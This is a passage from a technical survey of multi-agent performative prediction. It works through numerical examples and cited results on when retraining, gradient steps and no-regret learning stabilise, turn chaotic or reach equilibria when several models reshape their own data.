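The best fit is the average outcome, so after one round all learners deploy the same forecast. From then on the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = a + n·s·θₜ

The stable forecast is a/(1 − ns), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by ns. The theorem gives the same factor. If all n forecasts rise by 1, their sum rises by n but the long vector of forecasts moves by only √n, so each εᵢ is s√n. Since β and γ are equal for squared loss, R = √(n · s²n) = ns.

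With a = 1 and s = 0.15, the number of learners decides the outcome:

| Learners | Factor per round | Forecast at equilibrium | Rounds until less than 1% of the distance remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.82 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 10 | 44 |
| 7 | 1.05 | Not reached | Never |

Without feedback, the outcome would be 1. With six learners, the forecasts settle at 10, where they are correct and also cause nine-tenths of the outcome. With seven learners, forecasts that start at 0 rise to 1, 2.05 and 3.15 in the first three rounds and reach 33 after twenty. A stable equilibrium still exists at −20, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

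None of the seven developers could foresee this by testing a model on its own, because each learner would settle within three rounds without the others. An abrupt change like this at a critical value is called a phase transition, and *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) also uses the term for multi-agent performative prediction.

Now let the outcome depend on the average forecast instead of the sum:

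z = a + s(θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n

The factor is then s for any number of learners, so seven or seven thousand learners settle at 1.18 as quickly as one. Piliouras and Yu's collective influence, L, is ns when the learners' influence adds up and s when they share a fixed amount of it.

Which version applies depends on the environment. If a fixed number of drivers split among more navigation apps, each app redirects fewer of them, so the average fits better. If each new trading fund brings its own capital, its trades move the price on top of everyone else's, so the sum fits better. The theorem takes the sensitivities as given, so someone has to measure them again when a learner joins.

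### Updating in smaller steps

Learners can also move only part of the way towards the best fit. With step size η, where η = 1 is a full refit, the rule in the summed example becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(a + n·s·θₜ − θₜ)

Each round now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − η(1 − ns). Whether smaller steps help depends on the sign of s.

If s is negative, forecasts are self-defeating, as when drivers avoid a road because apps predict a jam. With seven learners and s = −0.3, ns is −2.1. Full refits overshoot, and forecasts that start at 0 go to 1, then −1.1, then 3.31. With a step of η = 0.5, the factor is −0.55 and the forecasts settle at 0.32. For forecasts to settle, η must be below 2/(1 + n|s|), which is about 0.65 for seven learners and 0.09 for seventy, so every learner must take smaller steps as others join.

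If s is positive and ns is above 1, forecasts are self-fulfilling and the factor is above 1 for every step size. For example, seven learners with s = 0.15 and η = 0.1 have a factor of 1.005. Their distance from the equilibrium still grows, but it doubles in 139 rounds instead of 15.

For the general model, Narang and colleagues prove that gradient steps converge whenever R is below 1, if the steps are small enough. For one larger step size, their proof requires R to be below 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29. Applied to a single learner, the small-step result shows that gradual updates are no less stable than full refits, which Perdomo and colleagues had left as an open question.

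A learner that estimates each step from one new case keeps fluctuating around the equilibrium, within a range that shrinks with the step size. Repeatedly halving the step brings the learner arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Narang and colleagues show that, for R below one half, feedback multiplies the number of steps needed by about 1/(1 − R)², which is 3.3 for the three learners in the table.

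Piliouras and Yu prove that steps that are too large can make the models move chaotically, not just in growing swings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even then, a mixture of the models deployed over time is stable if every learner is a no-regret learner. The next section covers both results.

### Reaching a Nash equilibrium

To reach a Nash equilibrium, learners generally have to follow Pᵢ + Qᵢ instead of Pᵢ alone. Even then they may fail, because convexity of each learner's loss doesn't guarantee that their combined movements lead anywhere. The usual condition for games is strong monotonicity. Write v(θ) for the list of all the learners' slopes Pᵢ + Qᵢ. The game is strongly monotone if, for some c above 0,

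(v(θ) − v(θ′))·(θ − θ′) ≥ c |θ − θ′|² for all θ and θ′

For a single learner, this means the performative risk is strongly convex. For several learners, it ensures that there is only one Nash equilibrium and that small gradient steps converge to it.

Narang and colleagues prove strong monotonicity, with c = (1 − 2R)γ for a common γ, under two conditions. The first is that R is below one half. This is half the limit for retraining because the feedback can lower c in two ways. It reduces the contribution of the Pᵢ from γ to (1 − R)γ, and the Qᵢ can subtract another Rγ.

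The second condition is that the inequality above must hold with c = 0 for a hypothetical game. In this game, the predictions used to compute each learner's loss are fixed, and learners choose what to deploy only for its effect on the data. For one learner, the condition means that the loss of any fixed model must be convex in the deployed model.

The limit of one half is exact for the single coin, whose performative risk curves upwards only if ε is below one half. In the summed example, the limit is stricter than necessary. The stable equilibrium there is also the Nash equilibrium, because a learner that already forecasts the average outcome correctly can't reduce the remaining noise. With s = 0.15, the theorem guarantees convergence to this equilibrium for at most three learners, although small steps along v also converge to it for four, five and six.

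The second condition always holds for two ride-hailing firms that set prices to maximize revenue when demand is linear in both prices. Narang and colleagues also simulate this case. They offer a simple check for election forecasters whose published margins discourage people from voting: each forecaster's effect on its own data must outweigh the effects of its rivals. In the summed example, three learners with equal influence already fail this check, although the condition holds for any number of them.

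A learner also has to find out what Qᵢ is. Narang and colleagues compare three methods by how many rounds they need to bring the expected squared distance from the Nash equilibrium below δ, where d is the total number of parameters:

| What the learner knows or does | Rounds needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Deploys randomly altered models and observes only its loss | d²/δ² |
| Knows how its own model shifts its data | 1/δ |
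| Estimates this shift while it learns | d/δ |

The second and third methods assume that the data shift linearly with the models:

zᵢ = ζᵢ + Aᵢθᵢ + A₋ᵢθ₋ᵢ

Here ζᵢ is random and does not depend on any model, the matrix Aᵢ describes the effect of learner i's own model, and A₋ᵢ describes the effects of its rivals' models. To compute Qᵢ, the learner needs only Aᵢ, since its data already reflect the rivals' effects. If it doesn't know Aᵢ, it can estimate the matrix from pairs of deployments. In each round, all learners deploy their current models once as they are and once with random noise added, and each compares the change in its data with the noise. This works only if the rivals take part, and it would be unusual for a bank to vary its interest rates at random.

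### Learners that want a common model

Regional branches of one company might have reason to agree on a model, while competitors have none. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) studies learners that seek such agreement, using the example of email servers that train a shared spam filter. Each server's users react only to that server's filter, so learner i's data come from Dᵢ(θᵢ). The servers look for a single model that best fits the pooled data of all their users once every server has deployed it.

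What matters here is the average sensitivity of the populations. Li and colleagues prove that retraining the common model converges if

(ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n < γ/β

They also prove that this limit is exact, since at or above it there are problems in which the models grow without bound. A refit on pooled data responds to the average slope, in which each of the n populations has a weight of only 1/n, so the largest sensitivity doesn't determine whether retraining settles.

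Sharing a model can stabilize one learner's forecasts but make another's less accurate. Suppose the average outcome is 10 + 1.2θ in the first region and 10 + 0.4θ in the second, where θ is the forecast, and both learners use squared loss. If they retrained separately, the first learner's forecasts would grow without bound, while the second's would settle at 16.7, which would be correct. If they agree on one model, the average sensitivity is 0.8 and the common forecast settles at 50. The average outcome is then 70 in the first region and 30 in the second, so the forecast is wrong by 20 in both.

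Li and colleagues point out that for equal sensitivities, R < 1 is stricter than their condition by a factor of √n. This comparison makes consensus look more useful than it is. Learners with separate populations don't affect each other unless they communicate, so each one settles if its own feedback ratio is below 1. Twenty-five such learners with a ratio of 0.5 all settle, even though R = 2.5. The actual benefit of consensus is that only the average sensitivity, rather than the largest, has to be below the limit.

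The servers can train jointly without sending their data to a central office. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues analyse, each server deploys its current model, collects one new case, averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, and takes a gradient step. With steps that shrink over time, the squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, and the squared disagreement between servers falls faster, in proportion to 1/t². A poorly connected network slows down only the early rounds. In a simulation with 25 servers in a ring, where the limit on average sensitivity was 1, the models settled at 0.9 and diverged at 1.01. The proof requires all servers to update at the same time.

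### Estimating the constants from data

To check any of these conditions, a developer needs values for β, γ and the sensitivities ε. The developer can set γ by choosing the loss, but β and ε depend on data that nobody has seen yet. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a platform that uses a feature x to predict an outcome z as θx, with squared loss. A unit change in z changes the slope of the loss by 2|x|, so β depends on the largest |x| that any future deployment might produce. The sensitivities are also hard to estimate, because the number of cases needed to estimate an earth mover's distance grows exponentially with the number of features.

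Zhong and colleagues therefore replace the product βᵢεᵢ with a single number, ε̂ᵢ, that learners can estimate as they retrain. A learner computes the average slope of its loss at the same model on the data from two successive rounds, and divides the difference by the distance that all the models together have moved. The largest such ratio so far is its estimate of ε̂ᵢ. The convergence proof works as before and requires

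γ > √( Σ ε̂ᵢ² )

For refits on samples, the proof requires γ to be more than twice the right-hand side. The method works for "arbitrary" distribution maps in the sense that it needs no formula for them, but ε̂ᵢ must be finite for all the models that retraining passes through and their weighted averages. A learner's estimate can be too low if the data react more strongly to models it has not tried yet.

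If γ is too small, the method raises it by adding a penalty (κ/2)|θᵢ|² to every learner's loss. This guarantees convergence but changes the problem, as Anagnostides and colleagues warn in the single-learner case. Zhong and colleagues set γ to 2.1 times the estimated sensitivity in their experiments. In the summed example, six learners settle at a correct forecast of 10 without the penalty. With the penalty at that setting, they settle at 1.01, while the outcome is 1.91. The seven learners that would have diverged now settle at 0.87, with the same outcome. Both groups are stable under the penalized loss, but their forecasts are about half the true value. Zhong and colleagues prove that their form of penalty has the smallest upper bound on this kind of shift among penalties of the same strength, but the bound can still be large.

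The same caution applies to their experiments. In a simulated oil market with 28 exporting countries, the method produced total revenue of $618 billion at the weakest feedback setting, compared with $433 billion for the best of five other methods. But the penalty discourages countries from changing their exports, and oil exporters as a group can earn more when each limits its exports. The higher revenue may therefore come from the restraint the penalty imposes, and it doesn't show that the method found a better equilibrium of the original market.

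Sampling error raises a separate problem, because an error in one round changes the data for the next. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, work out how these errors build up when each learner refits on N new cases per round. For large N, the error in the models of round t is approximately normal with covariance Σₜ/N, where

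Σₜ = Vₜ + J Σₜ₋₁ Jᵀ

Vₜ comes from the new sample, and the matrix J describes how the refitted models respond to small changes in the deployed ones. In the summed example, the variance of the learners' average forecast accumulates over rounds to 1/(1 − (ns)²) times the variance from a single round. This factor is 1.02 for one learner and 5.3 for six, so learners close to the threshold need several times as much data for the same precision.

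Zhang and colleagues use this result to construct confidence intervals for the models in each round. They assume that R is below 1, so a developer can't use the intervals to determine whether retraining will converge. An estimate of J could help, because near an equilibrium, retraining settles if all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in absolute value. In the summed example, the largest eigenvalue is ns.

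For Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model of how the data depend on everyone's deployed models and compute the equilibrium of the fitted model. Their confidence intervals cover the equilibrium of the best model of the chosen type, which may differ from the true Nash equilibrium if no model of that type is correct. Earlier work that they cite bounds the harm from this kind of error for a single learner. If losses lie between −1 and 1 and the best model misjudges the probability of any event by at most one percentage point, performative risk can exceed the optimum by up to 0.04, however many cases the learner collects.

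## Proofs about many learners: chaotic paths and stable averages

In the linear examples of the last section, learners that fail to settle drift away or swing ever more widely. Many real models can't do this because their parameters have to stay within a fixed range, but their paths can become chaotic when the learners' collective influence on the data is large. If every learner is no-regret, the mixture of their models over time is still stable however strongly they move the data, because the mixture averages over the path.

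### Funds that weigh two indicators

In the case that Piliouras and Yu simulate, each learner can be read as a hedge fund that predicts the outcome y as a weighted average of two indicators, x₁ and x₂. Fund i puts weight pᵢ on the first and 1 − pᵢ on the second, and the outcome is

y = x₀ − Σ λᵢ (pᵢx₁ + (1 − pᵢ)x₂)

Here x₀ is random noise and λᵢ is fund i's influence, so the collective influence L is the sum of the λᵢ. The minus sign makes the predictions self-defeating.

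The funds learn by exponentiated gradient. In each round, a fund multiplies each weight by exp(−ηg), where g is the slope of its loss as that weight changes, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rule is simplest in terms of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which run from minus infinity to infinity as p goes from 0 to 1:

log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) − η(g₁ − g₂)

In the simulation the indicators are independent with mean zero and variances 3 and 7, and the noise has variance 1. If all funds have the same p, squared loss gives g₁ = 6(1 + L)p and g₂ = 14(1 + L)(1 − p). The update is then

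log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) − 20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)

The funds stop moving at p = 0.7, which puts more weight on the less variable indicator. Each fund's expected loss is 1 + (1 + L)²(2.1 + 10(p − 0.7)²), so 0.7 is also the best common choice. Piliouras and Yu prove that the stable point has the lowest total loss throughout their model. Any harm from instability here therefore comes from the funds' movement, not from a bad equilibrium.

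### Eight learners settle and nine do not

Near 0.7, changing p by a small amount δ changes the log-odds by about δ/(0.7 × 0.3), or δ/0.21. Putting this into the update gives

δ′ = (1 − 0.21 × 20η(1 + L)) δ

The distance from 0.7 shrinks only if the factor in front of δ lies between −1 and 1, so 20η(1 + L) × 0.21 must be below 2. With a step size of 0.05 and an influence of 1 per fund, this means 1 + L must be below 9.52.

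| Funds | Factor near 0.7 | Long-run behaviour of p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | Settles at 0.7 almost at once |
| 8 | −0.89 | Settles at 0.7 after many shrinking swings |
| 9 | −1.10 | Alternates between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | −2.15 | Chaotic |

With fourteen funds and p starting at 0.2, the next twelve values of p are 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, 0.88, 0.33 and 0.99. A linear rule with a factor of −2.15 would make the swings grow without limit, but here p must stay between 0 and 1, so it keeps overshooting 0.7 by varying amounts. A tiny difference in the starting log-odds would grow about 27-fold over these twelve rounds. Piliouras and Yu find that the irregular movement persists when the funds estimate their slopes from small samples.

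Fourteen funds settle if the step size η is below about 0.032, and for L funds the limit is 0.476/(1 + L). Piliouras and Yu prove a broader version for any number of features. For given influences, learners with small enough steps converge to the stable equilibrium from any start with positive weights. Their step sizes can differ, as long as the ratio between them is bounded. The proof uses a potential, a single function of all the models whose minimum is the stable equilibrium. When steps are tiny, the models nearly follow a smooth curve along which the potential always falls. The theorem has some technical conditions, for example that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

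### What the chaos theorem covers

"Chaotic" has a precise meaning here, due to Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points in which any two, followed over time, satisfy

lim inf |pₜ − qₜ| = 0 and lim sup |pₜ − qₜ| > 0

The two paths come arbitrarily close again and again, but they also keep separating by more than some fixed distance. Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, however small, there is a level of collective influence above which the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. The influence can come from many learners or from one very large one.

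The proof covers the case of two features and constructs a path that rises in the first round but is below its starting point after the third. The features are labeled so that the equilibrium is below one half, and the path starts a little below the equilibrium. If L is large, the first update overshoots the equilibrium and takes p almost to 1. The second overshoots in the other direction and leaves p so close to 0 that the third can't bring it back to where it began. An earlier theorem about such paths implies that some starting point repeats exactly every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a cycle of length three implies chaos, along with cycles of every other length.

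The theorem doesn't establish how much influence is enough for chaos, and the chaos at L = 14 comes from a simulation. The proof also assumes that the two features have different variances, each larger than their covariance. And Li–Yorke chaos doesn't imply that typical starting points lead to irregular paths, since in some chaotic systems almost every path still ends in a regular cycle.

The proof also assumes that all learners use the same step size and start with the same model. In the fund example, the second assumption matters less than it seems. If the funds start apart, the general update shows how the gap between two of them changes:

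log-odds(pᵢ′) − log-odds(pⱼ′) = log-odds(pᵢ) − log-odds(pⱼ) − 20η(pᵢ − pⱼ)

The movement of the outcome affects both funds equally, so it cancels. At η = 0.05 the last term is pᵢ − pⱼ, which has the same sign as the gap in log-odds and is at most a quarter of its size. The gap therefore shrinks in every round, and the funds end up moving together even while their shared path is chaotic.

### What chaos costs

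The proof adapts earlier work on traffic. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study drivers who choose between two routes, each with a travel cost proportional to the number of drivers on it. If x is the share of drivers on the first route and b is its share at equilibrium, the drivers' learning rule is

log-odds(x′) = log-odds(x) − a(x − b)

This is the funds' rule with a = 20η(1 + L) and b = 0.7. For drivers, a is proportional to total demand and increases with the step size. The equilibrium repels nearby paths once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which Chotibut and colleagues call the carrying capacity of the network. Because the rule is the same, their proofs about its averages also apply to the funds.

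The time average of x tends to b even when the path is chaotic. To see why, add up the updates over T rounds. All the intermediate log-odds cancel, which leaves

average of x − b = (log-odds(x₀) − log-odds(x_T))/(aT)

The path soon enters and stays in a range that excludes 0 and 1, so the log-odds remain bounded and the right-hand side shrinks like 1/T. For the fourteen funds that start at 0.2, the average differs from 0.7 by at most 0.55/T, or about 0.0006 after 1,000 rounds. This result depends on linear costs. With polynomial costs, Chotibut and colleagues show that the costs of the two routes still balance over time, but the average share need not equal the equilibrium share.

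An observer who only sees long-run averages could therefore conclude that traffic is in equilibrium. The drivers pay more, however, because crowding on a bad day costs more than free roads save on a good one. Chotibut and colleagues express the average total cost as a multiple of the lowest possible cost:

1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

The equilibrium in this game has the lowest possible cost, so the usual economic measure of inefficiency, which compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, shows no loss. When the routes are identical (b = ½), the carrying capacity is a = 8. At a = 12, the share on the first route alternates between about 7 and 93 percent, and average travel costs are 74 percent above the optimum. As demand rises further, nearly everyone takes the same route each day and the cost approaches twice the optimum. This case never becomes chaotic. Almost every starting point leads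 to the two-day cycle, so behavior remains perfectly predictable even when the average cost is close to its maximum.

Real drivers differ in habits and in how quickly they react. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that chaos also occurs when agents start with different beliefs and use different step sizes. A single driver has no effect on traffic, so drivers are not drawn towards the same behaviour as the funds are, and the gap in log-odds between two drivers with the same step size never changes. Behaviour averaged over both the whole population and time still converges to the equilibrium, but the time average of one driver's behaviour may not converge. Costs again exceed those at equilibrium. In the paper's numerical experiments, some chaotic paths had lower costs than regular cycles, so more disorder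 does not necessarily mean more harm.

### Why learners without regret produce a stable mixture

The stability theorem concerns a different kind of average. Record the models that all learners deployed in rounds 1 to T, pick one of these rounds at random, and let every learner use its model from that round. The result is a stable mixture with tolerance δ if, for every learner i and every fixed alternative φ,

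average over t of E[ℓᵢ(z; θᵢ,ₜ)] ≤ average over t of E[ℓᵢ(z; φ)] + δ

where z comes from the data that all the models of round t produced together. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that δ is at most the largest average regret among the learners, in expectation over the data they sample. If every learner is a no-regret learner, the tolerance therefore falls to zero. The distribution maps can be anything at all, including ones that jump, and the number of learners doesn't appear in the bound.

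The proof is short because the inequality is almost a restatement of low regret. The only difference is that the theorem concerns expected losses, while a learner sees its loss on actual cases, say one per round. Fix an alternative φ and define its advantage in a round as the learner's loss minus the loss of φ. The expected advantage equals the observed advantage plus a sampling error:

- The observed advantages average at most Reg(T)/T, by the definition of regret.
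- The sampling errors have mean zero, because the learner chose its model before the case arrived. They behave like winnings in a series of fair bets, a sequence known as a martingale difference, so their expected sum is zero.

The distribution map can be arbitrary because standard no-regret algorithms work even when an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the learner's model. A population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent, whether or not it also reacts to other learners' models. The proof for many learners is therefore nearly the same as the proof for one.

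Ordinary methods qualify if the loss is convex. Suppose the permitted models lie within a distance w of each other and the slope of the loss is at most G. Gradient descent with steps of w/(G√t) in round t then has an average regret of at most 1.5Gw/√T. If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, steps of 1/(γt) reduce the bound to G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT), and refitting on all past data achieves the same bound. The paper uses a method that also takes the curvature of past losses into account to obtain a similar rate for squared loss and for the log loss used in classification, even where these are not strongly convex.

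Repeated risk minimization, which refits only on the latest round, has no such guarantee. When the seven self-defeating forecasters of the last section, whose average outcome is 1 − 2.1θ, refit this way, their forecasts swing more widely each round. If they use the average of all past outcomes instead, their forecasts go from 0 to 1, −0.05, 0.335 and 0.325, and settle at 0.323.

This also avoids the problem that a single stable model may not exist, as in the threshold example, or may be PPAD-hard to find. But the theorem still requires bounded losses and an algorithm whose regret vanishes, and without convexity there may be no such algorithm. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a counterexample with the loss 1 − (z − θ)² and models between 0 and 1. Suppose the outcome z always equals the deployed model θ. Every deployed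 model then has a loss of 1, the highest possible. On the same outcome, the models 0 and 1 would have losses lower by θ² and (1 − θ)², which average at least ¼ for every θ. So for any mixture of deployed models, one of these two models has an average loss at least ¼ lower, and no mixture is even approximately stable. Neural networks have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover them.

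### What the average leaves out

A mixture can be almost stable while the models in it never stop moving. Consider the seven self-fulfilling forecasters from the last section, whose average outcome is 1 + 1.05θ. Limit forecasts to between 0 and 100, so that losses are bounded, and let every forecaster use the average of all past outcomes:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1 + 0.05θₜ)/t

The forecast starts at 0 and reaches about 9 after a thousand rounds, when the outcome is about 10.5. After a million rounds, the forecast is about 21 and the outcome about 23. The forecasts are always too low and rising. Yet over the first thousand rounds, average regret is only about 0.01, while the average squared error, excluding noise in the outcome, is 1.9. No fixed forecast would have done much better, because it would have missed either the early outcomes or the late ones.

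The only stable equilibrium within the limits is for all seven to forecast 100, which produces an outcome of 106. Each forecast is then wrong by 6, the largest error possible for any common forecast in the range. If all seven forecast 0, each would be wrong by 1. Stability therefore does not guarantee low performative risk, whether there are many learners or one. Nor does it indicate how the people being predicted fare, unless the loss measures their welfare.

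The definition of a stable mixture, like that of a stable equilibrium, leaves out how the data would change if a learner deployed a different model. So a stable mixture is not even approximately a Nash equilibrium unless each learner's influence on the data is small or happens not to matter.

To use the mixture, the learners must also coordinate so that they all draw the same past round. Independent draws would combine models that never operated together, and the theorem doesn't cover the data those combinations would produce. The branches of one company could share a random number, but competing funds would have little reason to. Without coordination, the theorem describes only the learners' past record, not anything they could now deploy.

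### Why the chaotic funds are not a counterexample

The theorem allows chaotic paths but not persistent regret, and the funds in the chaotic example have persistent regret. Since the average of p tends to 0.7, the best fixed model in hindsight is 0.7 itself. Compare the average losses of the two, leaving out the part that doesn't depend on the movement:

- A fund that moves with the others loses 10(1 + L)² Var(p).
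- A fund that had stayed at 0.7, on the same data, would have lost 10L² Var(p).

The average regret is the difference, (1 + 2L) × 10 Var(p). It doesn't shrink to zero while p keeps moving, so funds with a fixed step size above the limit are not no-regret learners. Chotibut and colleagues find the same for drivers, whose average regret is total demand times the variance of x.

The average of the funds' models is the stable model, but the mixture of their models is not stable, because no fund ever deploys the average. Nine funds that alternate between 0.57 and 0.83 have an average model of 0.7, but their average regret is about 3.

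When there are many learners, a developer who measures only regret will also miss most of the loss caused by instability. The alternation raises each of the nine funds' loss by about 16 per round compared with everyone staying at 0.7, and regret accounts for less than a fifth of that increase. The rest comes from the data moving, which a fund can't avoid by holding its own model still. As L grows, regret's share of the added loss falls roughly in proportion to 2/L.

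### Shrinking the steps

Exponentiated gradient becomes a no-regret method if its steps shrink over time at a suitable rate. For example, the funds could use η = 0.05/√t in round t. The point 0.7 then becomes attracting once t exceeds (0.105(1 + L))². This happens by the third round for 14 funds, but takes about 110 rounds for 99 funds and about 11,000 for 999 funds.

Chotibut and colleagues make this point in general and conclude that shrinking steps are not a quick fix. The standard regret bound for drivers is proportional to the highest possible travel cost, which in turn is proportional to demand. Doubling demand therefore quadruples the number of rounds before the bound guarantees a given average regret. Researchers often rescale costs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the bound look small because, in a large city, one unit of cost then represents the worst traffic jam that all the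 drivers together could cause.

If the population also grows, the drivers can stay chaotic forever, and with steps proportional to 1/√t, demand that grows in proportion to √t is enough to cause this. The result doesn't contradict the stability theorem, which assumes bounded losses, because here losses grow with demand. A market that new trading agents keep joining may be closer to this case than to one with a fixed population.

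Adapting the step size doesn't necessarily prevent chaos either. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, study drivers who take smaller steps when one route has been clearly better on average and larger steps when the two have been about equal, since they then have little to lose by exploring. They prove that large populations still become Li–Yorke chaotic when the step size stays between two positive limits. The averaging result above suggests why. Even when traffic swings widely, the weighted average difference in cost between the routes tends to zero, so the rule raises the step size towards its maximum when smaller steps are most needed.

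The problem also arises with methods other than exponentiated gradient. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the analysis of two-route games to a broader family of methods. Each method makes the choice that minimizes the sum of cumulative past cost and a penalty on extreme choices. In exponentiated gradient, that penalty is based on entropy.

### Reaching a stable mixture in fewer deployments

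Regret can vanish too slowly to be useful. Under the bound for gradient descent on convex losses, halving the tolerance takes four times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of cases a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a single learner, they give a method whose number of deployments grows like d·log(1/δ), up to smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance then adds a roughly constant number of deployments. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is below 1/d.

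The method builds on another proof that stable mixtures exist. That proof uses a game in which a developer picks a mixture and a critic picks the fixed alternative that beats it by the most. If the critic chose first, the developer could deploy the critic's model, and the critic would gain nothing. By the minimax theorem, the order of the moves doesn't change the value of the game when losses are convex. So for any positive tolerance, there is a mixture that no fixed alternative beats by more than that tolerance, although a tolerance of exactly zero may not be achievable.

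To find such a mixture, the developer deploys a model and measures the slope of its loss on the resulting data. The developer uses the slope to identify alternatives that would not beat the deployed model on those data, and sets them aside. The next model deployed comes from the middle of the remaining region, so each deployment removes a sizeable part of it. Once the region is small enough, the developer computes weights for the deployed models without further deployments.

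If the feedback ratio ρ is at most 1, the developer doesn't need to randomize. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of the models in their mixture is then a stable model, within the same tolerance. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can cycle forever, and the number of deployments doesn't increase as ρ approaches 1. The proof relies on their method producing slightly stronger stability than the definition of a stable mixture requires.

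Farina and Perdomo leave open whether the method extends to several learners. The method depends on choosing where to deploy next, but a learner that shares its population with others controls only its own part of the joint model.

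## Agents that act over many steps

The results so far assume that a population reacts only to the models now in use. But when a bank publishes its fourth scoring rule, borrowers' responses also depend on how they adapted to the first three. Many systems also take actions as well as make forecasts. A recommender or a self-driving car follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and each action affects the situations that come next. The population's memory and the system's sequences of actions both weaken the guarantees of the earlier sections.

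### Populations that remember earlier models

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the new model. In one of their examples, the population mixes the two:

Dₜ = (1 − w) Dₜ₋₁ + w D(θₜ)

D(θₜ) is the response the population would eventually settle on if θₜ stayed in use, and w is the weight of that response in each round. In the memoryless case, w = 1.

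Suppose the settled response to a forecast θ has the average a + bθ, and the learner refits with squared loss every round. The refit equals the latest average outcome, so

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + w(a + bθₜ − θₜ)

This is exactly the rule for a learner that takes steps of size w in a population without memory, so a population that responds slowly has the same effect as a learner that takes small steps. Memory can stabilize self-defeating forecasts, but it only delays the divergence of self-fulfilling ones.

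Memory can also strengthen the response instead of diluting it. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + εθ, where θ is the forecast. With ε = 0.6 and no memory term, retraining would settle at a forecast of 2.5. With the memory term, each refit replaces θ with 1 + 1.2θ, and the forecasts grow without limit. One round after the model changes, the outcome has moved by only 0.6 per unit of change in the forecast. If the model then stays in place, the outcome keeps drifting until it has moved by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 per unit. A developer who measured the response after one round would put the feedback ratio well below 1 and wrongly expect retraining to settle.

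The general theorem has the same explanation. Let ε limit how far the new data move per unit change in the model, and also per unit change in the old data. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Rearranging gives

(ε/(1 − ε)) · β/γ < 1

This is the memoryless condition with the one-round sensitivity, ε, replaced by the long-run sensitivity, ε/(1 − ε). The same replacement changes the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models from 2Kε/γ to 2Kε/(γ(1 − ε)), where an optimal model is one with the lowest loss once the population has settled.

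The condition is exact for the additive example but far too strict for the mixing rule. Because β is never smaller than γ, the theorem can apply to the mixing rule only when w is above one half. In the forecasting example, though, if retraining settles when w = 1, it settles for every positive value of w.

People may also learn about a new model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated credit scoring with three groups. One reacted to a new model at once, another one round late and the third two rounds late. At the middle of three feedback strengths, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, after which the groups converged. When the lender waited for all groups to catch up before retraining, the difference was still 2.09 percent.

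### A stable model that moves

Lee and Zrnic study a similar mixture, but its second component is outside data Pₜ that no model has affected. The outside share α weakens the feedback, so each refit multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. Retraining can therefore work even when ρ is above 1, but the stable model now changes whenever Pₜ does.

Suppose the population's response is 1 + 1.2θ, the outside data have the average p, and α = 0.25. The average outcome is then 0.75 + 0.9θ + 0.25p, and the stable forecast is 7.5 + 2.5p. A one-unit rise in p moves the outcome by 0.25 directly, but by 2.5 once the learner has fully adjusted to the effects of its own forecasts. Close to the threshold, this feedback means that a modest drift in the outside data can produce a large drift in outcomes.

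Lee and Zrnic prove that the learner's total excess loss, relative to each round's stable model, is at most proportional to its initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that model moves. They test this in a simulation, based on data from 30,000 people, in which loan applicants adjust their features to raise their scores. Retraining did best if the outside population's share shrank quickly when that population jumped at random every round, and if the share stayed large when the population stayed fixed.

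### What remains of the no-regret guarantee

No-regret learners need none of these conditions, though their losses must still be bounded. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows, with almost the same proof as before, that their average loss ends up no worse than that of any fixed model on the same data, no matter how the data depend on past deployments.

However, the guarantee now describes a sequence of models instead of a mixture. A past model drawn at random can be expected to produce the same kind of data as before only if the population has no memory. With memory, the data from round 50 also depend on the 49 earlier models, so redeploying the round 50 model later may produce different data. The comparison with fixed models is also less informative, because it evaluates each alternative on a history that the learner's own models created. The population might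 have reached a very different state if the alternative had been in use from the start.

### Policies that change their own environment

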